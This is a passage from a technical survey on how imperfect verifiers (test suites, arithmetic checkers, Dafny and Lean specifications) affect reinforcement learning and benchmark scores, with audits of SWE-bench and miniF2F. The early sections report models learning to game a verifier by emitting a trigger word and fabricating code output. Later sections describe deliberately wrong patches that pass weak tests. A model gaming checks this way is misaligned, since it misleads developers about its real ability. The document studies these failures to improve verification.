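Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematic false positives did much more harm. When near misses counted as right, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so nearly every answer earned the reward and progress stalled.

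The two trigger words had different effects because different behaviour came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but with "python" the models learned to write something that looked like Python code and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average a model's answers containing a trigger really are. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with worse answers and to a plateau when they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers mostly faded away.

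The starting FPR predicted these outcomes poorly. One verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, and another only if they were too low. Each accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the verifier that allowed both, but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

The effect of a false positive also depends on how reliably it occurs and on the starting model. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally, probably because a right answer then earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong answer with the trigger. The error had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because it never wrote "python" during training.

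Using a correct verifier every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one every second step. The main limitation is that Egashira and colleagues designed these errors themselves, for a single arithmetic task. Their results show that systematic errors can have these effects, but not how often the errors of real test suites do.

### An experiment with a real test suite

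Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on a real test suite with training on a stricter one. Two copies of a model trained on the same 250 MBPP problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run, and preregistered the hypothesis and margin for the main comparison.

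The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The figures below are for the Qwen model unless stated otherwise.

Training on the original tests did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On 292 problems not used for training, with both copies scored on the extra tests, the copy trained on the stricter tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. However, training improved scores by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement.

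The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, with no matching gain in ability. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would therefore have overestimated how much the model had improved.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs and estimated that 47.57% had real bugs (95% interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs that the problem didn't allow, or time limits. The estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang identified more of these cases. It was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, whose failures Zhang examined less thoroughly. Unlike the main comparison, this analysis was exploratory.

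About 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, roughly half of what a simple comparison of the two test suites would suggest. Estimating a verifier's FPR with a stricter verifier therefore requires checking a sample of the disagreements by hand.

#### An audit before training

Zhang could predict which problems would produce these apparent false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share measures precision, since it leaves out wrong programs that fail the original tests. It had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of apparent false positives among rewarded programs during training. The correlation barely changed after controlling for difficulty, and was 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models.

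On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were apparent false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. These apparent false positives were so concentrated that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of them. A developer could not have seen this concentration from the average error rate.

#### Why the damage was small

Apparent false positives stayed an almost constant share of rewarded programs, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. That share should have risen if training had taught the model to exploit the tests. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so the original tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common. On the problem with the most persistent bugs, all 55 buggy programs that Zhang confirmed were different, so no single wrong program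 had replaced the others.

This is compatible with the collapses that Egashira and colleagues found. In their experiments, writing "python" earned a reward on every problem, so a model could learn one habit and use it everywhere. A wrong MBPP program usually earns a reward only on its own problem. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every passing program was an apparent false positive. But the mistakes rewarded in these groups differ from problem to problem, which gives the model little to generalise from.

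The experiment was also small, using models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short, simple problems. Zhang's reward counts imply about 6,400 programs per run, or 800 groups of eight. Each problem therefore came up only about three times, which gave training few chances to reinforce a persistent false positive.

Zhang partly addressed this with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, and again found no growth in the share of groups in which only apparent false positives earned reward. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. We can infer little from either about larger models that train for longer on harder tasks.

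### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do it. Their backward correction replaces each score, 1 or 0, with

(score − FPR) ÷ J.

For the lenient verifier, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.14 and a rejected one scores −0.29. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, dividing by a small J magnifies the randomness of individual verdicts. With J = 0.1, an accepted answer scores 10 more than a rejected one.

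The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR, or 1 − TPR). It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1. For the lenient verifier, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones, so training discourages wrong answers on average and thereby makes right ones more likely. Developers can estimate the FNR during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

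Either correction has to skip the usual step of subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, because that step cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the scores.

Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a rule-based mathematics checker, using a small AI verifier to estimate the FNR. Across four models, the correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over training on the checker's verdicts alone. It was also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rates than the backward correction was.

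The corrections assume the same error rates for every task and answer, but they can help even when the rates vary. In one experiment, the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, with an FPR of 20% throughout. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The uncorrected result seems to conflict with the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts improvement when J is positive, as it was for every format (0.75 or 0.35).

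Persistent false positives are harder to correct. In the earlier example with 95 perfect test suites and five bad ones, the average FPR is 0.05 and the average J is 0.95. The backward correction gives every accepted answer a score of (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1, including the wrong programs on the five bad problems. Using each problem's own rates doesn't help either, because the verdicts on those five contain no information about correctness, so J is zero and the formula divides by it.

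Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang trained models on wrong reference answers drawn from the models' own mistakes, the forward correction didn't help, even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### Using Youden's index in a score

Youden's index (J) is most useful when calculated for each task separately. A task where J is zero or negative is unsuitable for training with that verifier, even if the average J across tasks is high. A score for a set of tasks should therefore give the share of such tasks as well as the average J. Where the verifier's errors are close to random, halving J roughly doubles the training needed.

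The index can't rank verifiers whose errors differ in kind. In the arithmetic experiments, a verifier that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of 0.5 and lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's performance by 3.4 points. A verifier that accepted wrong answers containing "python" had a much higher J at the start, because few answers contained the word, but training on its verdicts destroyed the model's ability. The score therefore also needs to include whether the accepted wrong answers share a feature that would earn a reward on many tasks. An ordinary sample may not reveal such a feature, which is a reason to search for exploits deliberately.

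Because J can change as the model learns, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring it on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Doing this for every task takes more answers than a small audit provides. On one MBPP problem, only four of the 16 audit programs passed the original tests, and all four also passed the extra ones. Zhang calculates that the true share of passing programs that were apparent false positives could still have been as high as 60%. Developers can use an audit of this size to choose which test suites to repair first, but it can't establish that a particular task is safe to train on.

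## Coverage: what a test suite fails to check

Many persistent false positives come from requirements that the tests never check, such as the decimals in the HumanEval list problem or SymPy's imaginary coordinates. These are gaps in the verifier's coverage. Programmers also use "coverage" more narrowly, to mean the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A test suite can run every line and still check only half of what the task requires.

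### Lines, mutants and requirements

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years, which must also be divisible by 400. The tests cover 2023, 2024 and 1996, and a solver submits a one-line function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. The tests run every line of this function, and the function passes every test. Adding 1900 to the tests would expose the mistake, because the function treats 1900 as a leap year.

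Line coverage doesn't reveal this mistake because the function has no lines for the missing rule. Measuring coverage on a correct solution instead can help. If the correct function handles century years on a separate line, coverage will show that the original three tests never run that line. But a test can run a line without checking the behaviour it affects, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies.

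Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tester makes copies of a correct program, puts a small deliberate fault in each, and counts how many of these copies (mutants) fail at least one test. For requirement coverage, the tester lists the task's requirements and counts how many have at least one test. The leap-year task has four requirements, which cover ordinary years, years divisible by 4, most century years, and century years divisible by 400.

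| Fault planted in the correct function | Tests: 2023, 2024, 1996 | With 1900 | With 1900 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every year | caught | caught | caught |
| Rejects every year | caught | caught | caught |
| Omits the century rule | missed | caught | caught |
| Rejects all century years | missed | missed | caught |
| Checks divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | missed | missed | missed |
| **Mutants caught** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
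| **Requirements checked** | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Lines run (one-line solution)** | all | all | all |

The mutant that survives every test treats 2022 as a leap year. The tests do check a non-leap year, 2023, but the fault doesn't affect odd years. Counting the requirements that the tests cover therefore doesn't show how well they check each one. Mutation testing can't reveal a missing test for a requirement that the program's developer overlooked, because a mutant can only break something the original program does.

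The verifier's FPR on the mutants is the share that pass its tests, which is 60% with the original three tests. This rate predicts the FPR on a solver's answers only if the mutants resemble the solver's mistakes.

*Veritas* audited DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks, using a simple kind of mutant, the correct patch with one piece removed. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete patch still got full marks. Some of the missing pieces may not have mattered much, so this doesn't mean that the checks would accept a seriously wrong patch on a third of the tasks.

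### How many wrong patches pass

Audits of SWE-bench report very different rates of wrong acceptances, partly because they count different things.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the developers' fixes and on patches from AI agents. When a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task requires a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing data in its two inputs. The original test only covers data missing from both inputs at once, so it passed a patch that gives an error when data is missing from just one.

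*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write tests for the issue, add tests for relevant lines that those tests didn't run, and then write plausible but wrong patches and tests to catch them. One task involves passing a database password to another program, which requires the password to be text. The original test only tried a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password, such as a number, to text.

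Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found the SymPy example, ran all the developers' available tests instead of only the test files that SWE-bench uses. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked whether a task's tests would accept any of the patches that a language model had deliberately written to be wrong.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | Passing patches on the 23 of 300 tasks with weak tests | 170 of 599 wrong (28%) |
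| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches on the 26 of 500 tasks with weak tests | 92 of 584 wrong (16%) |
| *UTBoost* tests, rerun for *SWE-ABS* | Passing patches from 30 leading agents on all 500 Verified tasks | 105 of 11,041 rejected (1%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | The same patches | 2,184 of 11,041 rejected (20%) |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Passing patches from three agents on Verified | 68 of 877 failed the developers' other tests (8%) |
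| Rajan | Verified tasks | 11 of 49 accepted a deliberately wrong patch (22%) |

The *UTBoost* rates look high because they exclude every task where the extra tests found no weakness. Across all tasks, the same tests reject only about 1% of passing patches. The *SWE-ABS* tests reject about 20 times as many, so a low rate may only mean that the audit's tests were weak.

Rajan's figure is the share of tasks where at least one wrong patch passes the tests, even if those tests would reject almost every mistake that agents make in practice. The first version of the paper reported 14 of 49 tasks (about 28.5%), but for three of those 14, the only patches accepted were actually correct fixes. It also reported 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks. That count relies on the attacking model's own description of its actions, because the patches were not available to recheck. The rate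 also depends on the attacker. A newer model, shown part of the correct fix, got wrong patches past the tests on 28 of the same 49 Verified tasks.

The *SWE-ABS* tests lowered the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points on Verified and 16.5 on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, so the harder tasks didn't have better tests.

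Some wrong patches pass even though the benchmark includes a test that they fail. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its original parser misread some test names, for example when a name and its result were on different lines. By correcting the parser, *UTBoost* found 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. A coverage measure should therefore count only tests whose results affect the verdict.

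### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also require something that the task description doesn't include. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or description in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for functionality that the description left out in 18.8%.

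One of these tasks is to improve the diagrams generated by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a SymPy task, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed together, but the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. If none of the other 362 tasks had such problems, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%.

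In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI judges read each task's description and tests and decide whether the tests were overspecified, meaning that some reasonable, correct fix would fail them. Both judges found overspecified tests in 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). On tasks where the answer was already known, they caught 100 of 112 overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones. If those rates hold for all of Verified, the misses and false alarms nearly cancel, and the true share is between 22% and 23%. However, the known tasks were clear cases, so the judges may be less accurate on borderline ones.

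One Django task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests pass only if the field returns "0-0-0", although returning the submitted values would also prevent the crash.

Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the issue but broken nothing else. With the looser tests, 1,331 (61%) passed. Loosening a test will let more patches pass even if the original was fair, so they did the same on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 120 of 417 patches (29%) passed, and 96 of the 120 came from just five tasks.

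For leading agents, both kinds of error are large. The *SWE-ABS* tests would remove an average of 73 solved tasks per agent, while the looser tests would add a median of 45. The 45 is an upper bound because some of the newly passing patches may be wrong. The errors partly cancel in an agent's overall score, so the score may be more accurate than the individual verdicts. This doesn't help someone training a model on those verdicts or deciding whether to use a particular patch.

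Overspecified tests also favour solvers that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django 4.1 had introduced this parameter. A solver may pass such a test because it remembers the answer.

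### Fixing one error can cause the other

Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass, because every patch must still pass the old tests. Adding tests therefore can't raise either the false positive rate or the true positive rate.

Suppose a test suite accepts 95 of 100 right patches and 20 of 100 wrong ones. A new test catches 12 of those 20 wrong patches, but it also requires exact wording in an error message, which makes 19 of the 95 right patches fail. The false positive rate falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the true positive rate falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Precision rises from 83% to 90%, so an accepted patch is more likely to be right. But Youden's index falls from 0.75 to 0.68, which would make training slightly slower if the errors were random.

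*SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53, where the tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. It calls this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but that figure is the share of tasks affected, and the share of correct patches those tests would reject could be higher or lower. It corrected the tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks produced nearly a quarter of the rejections, and those rejections most need an independent check.

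Writing tests from the developers' fix naturally produces such tests, because the fix contains many choices that the task left open. *TestJack* (2026) proposes writing tests from the task description instead, and using the fix only to confirm that each test's expectations are correct. That confirmation is useful because model-written tests can be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close gaps, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix, including one that expected a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes.

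A test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix can still reject other correct patches or accept wrong ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a set of 619 tasks for checking AI-written tests against many patches per task. The best system's tests distinguished the faulty code from the developers' fix on 59% of tasks, but they also gave the expected verdict on every other patch in the sample on only 9% of tasks. The expected verdicts came from the original benchmarks' tests, so some may be wrong.

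Loosening tests can let incorrect solutions pass. One of Aggarwal and Hu's revised tests accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint, including an incorrect one such as `/tmp/pylint`. They also inspected some of the newly passing patches from the five unflagged tasks where most new passes occurred. On four of those tasks, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

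Repaired tests should be run on both correct and incorrect patches. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) had 5,688 stored attempts at 237 tasks. Whenever they changed a task's tests, they reran that task's stored patches to see which verdicts changed. They still had to discard 35 tasks, including some whose tests left requested functionality unchecked and couldn't be repaired without changing the task.

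A test suite can still accept wrong patches after a large repair. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-bench Pro that cut it from 731 tasks to 642 and strengthened the verifier on every remaining task. Rajan sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and, for 23 of them, found a wrong patch that passes.

### How far to trust an audit

Most of these audits use AI models to find defects, and their accuracy depends heavily on what counts as finding one. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, a set of tasks whose creators later acknowledged a defect. The auditing model sees only the original version of each task. It succeeds under a loose rule if it flags the task for any reason, but a strict rule requires it to identify the actual defect.

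For example, suppose a task's tests require a function name that the description omits, but the auditor reports a missing software package. The loose rule counts this as a success, although a developer who acted on the report would fix the wrong thing. Under this rule, an auditor that flagged every task would find 100% of the defective ones. In the experiments, the loose rule overstated recall, the share of known defects found, by up to 54 percentage points. Under the strict rule, an auditor based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the defects, which is useful for deciding where people should look first.

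Auditing models can also be biased about what caused a failure. When GPT-5.4 had access to the software that runs the tests, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Weaker models in *Verifying the Verifiers* had the opposite bias and attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. That paper's best auditor, which could run code, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

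Human reviewers don't provide a perfect standard either. In a study by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro. A pipeline of AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while software engineers found 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline for 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier to use SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified.

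Generated tests often reveal that a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix, but someone then has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. Wang, Pradel and Liu found such differences in 260 of their 877 patches. They inspected 77 of those 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

An audit's result can depend heavily on how it handles uncertain cases. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from leading models on DeepSWE and found that 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference fix on something the instructions required. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of them (3.5% of all the patches) were wrong, and a stricter AI review confirmed 12 (0.9%). The *TestJack* audit found 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts wrong. The two audits used different attempts and models, but much of the gap probably comes from how readily each treats a difference as an error.

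Claimed repairs to a test suite should also be checked. In one of Rajan's experiments, an AI judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight weak tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

The best evidence that a test suite wrongly accepted a patch is a runnable test, traceable to a stated requirement, that the correct fix passes and the accepted patch fails. No equivalent evidence exists for a wrong rejection. As Aggarwal and Hu note, a failing patch may be wrong or a correct alternative, and telling which requires judging what an informally worded task asks for. Estimates of wrong rejections will therefore usually be less certain than estimates of wrong acceptances.

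### Which measure predicts wrong acceptances

Of the three measures, mutants caught has the best evidence behind it. The *SWE-ABS* researchers recorded how many of the 500 Verified tasks had at least one passing patch that failed their new tests:

| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial AI-written tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
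| Plus tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Writing tests to increase line coverage barely helped, while writing tests to catch mutants exposed weaknesses on another 53 tasks. The patches these tests rejected came from real agents, so the mutants helped find gaps that matter in practice. The comparison somewhat favours mutants, because the initial tests may already have run most of the relevant lines, leaving little for the coverage step to add. It also measures how useful mutants are for writing tests, which doesn't quite show that suites with higher mutation scores accept fewer wrong patches.

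Mutants can also reveal gaps that an attacker misses. Rajan corrupted the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks, for instance by adding noise or shuffling rows, and found that the graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when all the locations of the minimum were missing. A language model also tried to write wrong solutions that would pass these five graders, but none of its one-shot attempts succeeded.

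Unchecked requirements show where a wrong answer could pass, but they don't reliably indicate how often one does. Rajan replayed successful runs on 22 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, chosen mostly because their tests check few of the stated requirements. Of the 142 runs that passed again, Rajan found four (3%) that were wrong. Capable agents probably do most of the unchecked work anyway. But a model in training may stop doing work that earns no reward, so unchecked requirements could matter more during training.

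A verifiability score should therefore include the share of mutants caught and how the mutants were made. It should also include the share of correct alternative solutions accepted, since a suite that rejects everything catches every mutant. Auditors need to exclude mutants that behave exactly like the correct program, because no fair test can catch them. *SWE-ABS* identified these by a majority vote of three language models, and any mistakes in that vote would distort both shares.

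These figures should come with a list of unchecked requirements, because mutants of the reference solution can't reveal what that solution leaves out. In two of the training tasks Rajan examined, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the reported issue earned full reward. Line coverage is useful mainly when it is low, since tests can't check code they never run.

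The share of mutants missed depends on which faults the auditor chose to plant, as with Abrich's planted errors, so it shouldn't be used directly as the FPR in the precision formula.

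## Specifications: what a checked proof does and does not show

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every possible input, but only for the requirements that someone has written into the specification.

### From intention to running program

A proof-based check has four steps:

1. Someone decides what they want and usually describes it in ordinary language.
2. A person or an AI model translates the description into a formal statement.
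3. A solver writes a proof of that statement, or a program with a proof that it meets the statement, and the checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the result is a program, a compiler turns it into code that runs alongside other software.

The checker covers only the third step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the core of the proof checker Lean a "trust boundary" because everything before and after it needs another kind of validation. The third step is very reliable apart from occasional bugs in the checker, so false positives come mostly from the other three steps, and they are persistent.

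IronFleet, a system that runs across several computers, had a gap at the second step. Its developers proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program carried out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. Silva, Amaral and colleagues recount in *DafnyCert* (2026) that other researchers removed the protection against duplicate requests with a small patch, and the faulty program still passed. AppWorld's tests similarly failed to detect a repeated payment request.

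### Strong and weak specifications

A Dafny specification has a precondition, which determines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the outputs they allow:

- **Strong:** there is at least one valid input, and every valid input has exactly one allowed output.
- **Weak:** some valid input has more than one allowed output.
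- **Vacuous:** no input is valid.
- **Infeasible:** some valid input has no allowed output.

No program can meet an infeasible specification, so such a specification can't produce false positives. A vacuous specification has no valid inputs on which a program could fail, so it accepts any program.

The VeriEquivBench benchmark includes a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. If the ladder has a single rung at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1, the right answer is 462. The benchmark labels the method's specification strong, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. Dafny therefore proves a program that always returns 0 correct for every ladder.

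Silva and colleagues built a tool, also called DafnyCert, that produces evidence anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is strong, the tool has Dafny prove, using only the specification, that two calls with the same input must return the same output. To show that a specification is weak, it changes the program until it finds a version that still passes but gives a different output on some valid input.

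They applied this to 3,910 methods from the VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis benchmarks. The tool settled 91.3% of them, and an AI agent supplied the evidence for nearly all the rest. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. These verdicts differed from the benchmarks' own labels for 638 methods (16.3%).

VeriEquivBench gives one label to a whole file, so the fairest comparison uses files with a single method. Of the 359 such files labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) had weak specifications. People rather than AI models labelled Dafny-Synthesis, and its labels were wrong less often. The labels differed from the verdicts on 20 of 218 methods, and 19 of those were labelled strong but had weak specifications.

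The 70.2% partly reflects how VeriEquivBench assigned its labels. A language model translated each problem into a specification, which the benchmark labelled strong without requiring any program to pass it. Some of these specifications have no postcondition at all. Silva and colleagues also left out methods that Dafny couldn't verify. Methods are easier to verify against weak specifications, so weak ones are probably overrepresented among the 359.

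In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) planted small faults in 794 real-world Dafny programs and examined by hand 284 of the faulty versions that still passed verification. They found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. In their introductory example, a program lists the elements that two arrays share. The specification requires everything in the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. A program that always returns an empty list therefore passes.

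The rates in the two studies aren't comparable. Amaral and colleagues counted specifications they judged would benefit from strengthening, while Silva and colleagues counted every specification that allows two different outputs for the same input.

### Strong but wrong, weak but right

The number of allowed outputs doesn't show whether they are the right ones. Suppose the specification for the earlier leap-year function requires it to return "true" exactly when the year is divisible by 4. Every year then has one allowed output, so the specification is strong. But the allowed output for 1900 is wrong, so Dafny would accept the faulty function and reject a correct one. Mutants of the faulty function wouldn't reveal the problem, because the specification rejects any program that behaves differently from that function. Silva and colleagues found one real case in Dafny-Synthesis, where the specification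 allows a single behaviour that doesn't match the task description.

A weak specification can still be correct. Suppose the task is to find the position of any 7 in a list. In the list 7, 3, 7, the first and third positions are both acceptable, so a specification that allows both is weak but correct. Requiring the first position would make the specification strong, but it would then reject some correct programs, as overspecified tests do. Silva and colleagues therefore treat weakness as proof of a fault only when the task has a single right answer.

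What matters is whether the outputs that the specification allows are the same as the outputs that would do the intended task:

| Specification and input | Allowed outputs | Acceptable outputs | Strength | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder: result is at least 0 (rung at 463, steps of 1) | 0, 1, 2, … | 462 | Weak | False positives |
| Leap year: divisible by 4 (1900) | true | false | Strong | False positives and false negatives |
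| Position of any 7 (7, 3, 7) | first, third | first, third | Weak | None |
| Position of the first 7, when any will do (7, 3, 7) | first | first, third | Strong | False negatives |

The valid inputs need the same comparison. If the leap-year precondition excluded century years, the divisible-by-4 rule would be right for every valid input. The specification would be strong and Dafny would accept the program, but the program would still give the wrong answer for 1900.

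### Misstated theorems

A theorem's formal statement can go wrong in similar ways, although a theorem has no outputs to count. If the statement drops part of the conclusion, it becomes easier to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, it is vacuous, and any conclusion follows. If it leaves out a necessary assumption, it may be false and therefore impossible to prove.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Its contributors have corrected 291 misstatements, which the paper sorts by origin:

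| Origin | Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changed what a limit applied to |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's highest power |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The translator left out an assumption that the source gave |
| Source lacks detail | Implicit convention | 23 | The source meant only large enough numbers, but the formal version covered all of them |
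| Source not as intended | Reporting | 15 | "At most" in one paper became "equal to" in another |
| Source not as intended | Mathematical | 1 | The published wording of Erdős problem 728 |

The polynomial example is vacuous. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its highest power are zero. Since zero is even, no polynomial can satisfy the condition.

About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation. That share may be lower among undiscovered errors, because comparing a formal statement with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source.

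The paper also reports an audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements, and there may be more. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could lead Lean to accept a proof that falls short of the intended theorem.

#### Effects on benchmark scores

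Older benchmarks have had far more errors. miniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems that researchers often use to test AI theorem provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the formal and informal versions did not match for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and found 16 problems that were impossible to prove as written.

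They then had one AI system translate each problem into Lean and another try to prove it. On the original test set, the best pair of systems proved 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems earned no credit. More than a third of the accepted proofs therefore proved something much easier than the competition problem. On a corrected version of the test set, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so only about 6% of accepted proofs were of greatly simplified problems.

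Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F. The checks look for features of Lean that can silently change a statement's meaning. For example, in Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable proof that something was wrong. Half of those concerned axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof) in one benchmark, ProverBench. Many of the versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates.

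Two corrected versions of miniF2F still had eight proven findings each. A repaired benchmark therefore needs a new audit, as repaired test suites do.

Misstatements can also lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had proven defects and were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. As with tests that are too strict or too loose, the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a total score.

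#### Errors in definitions

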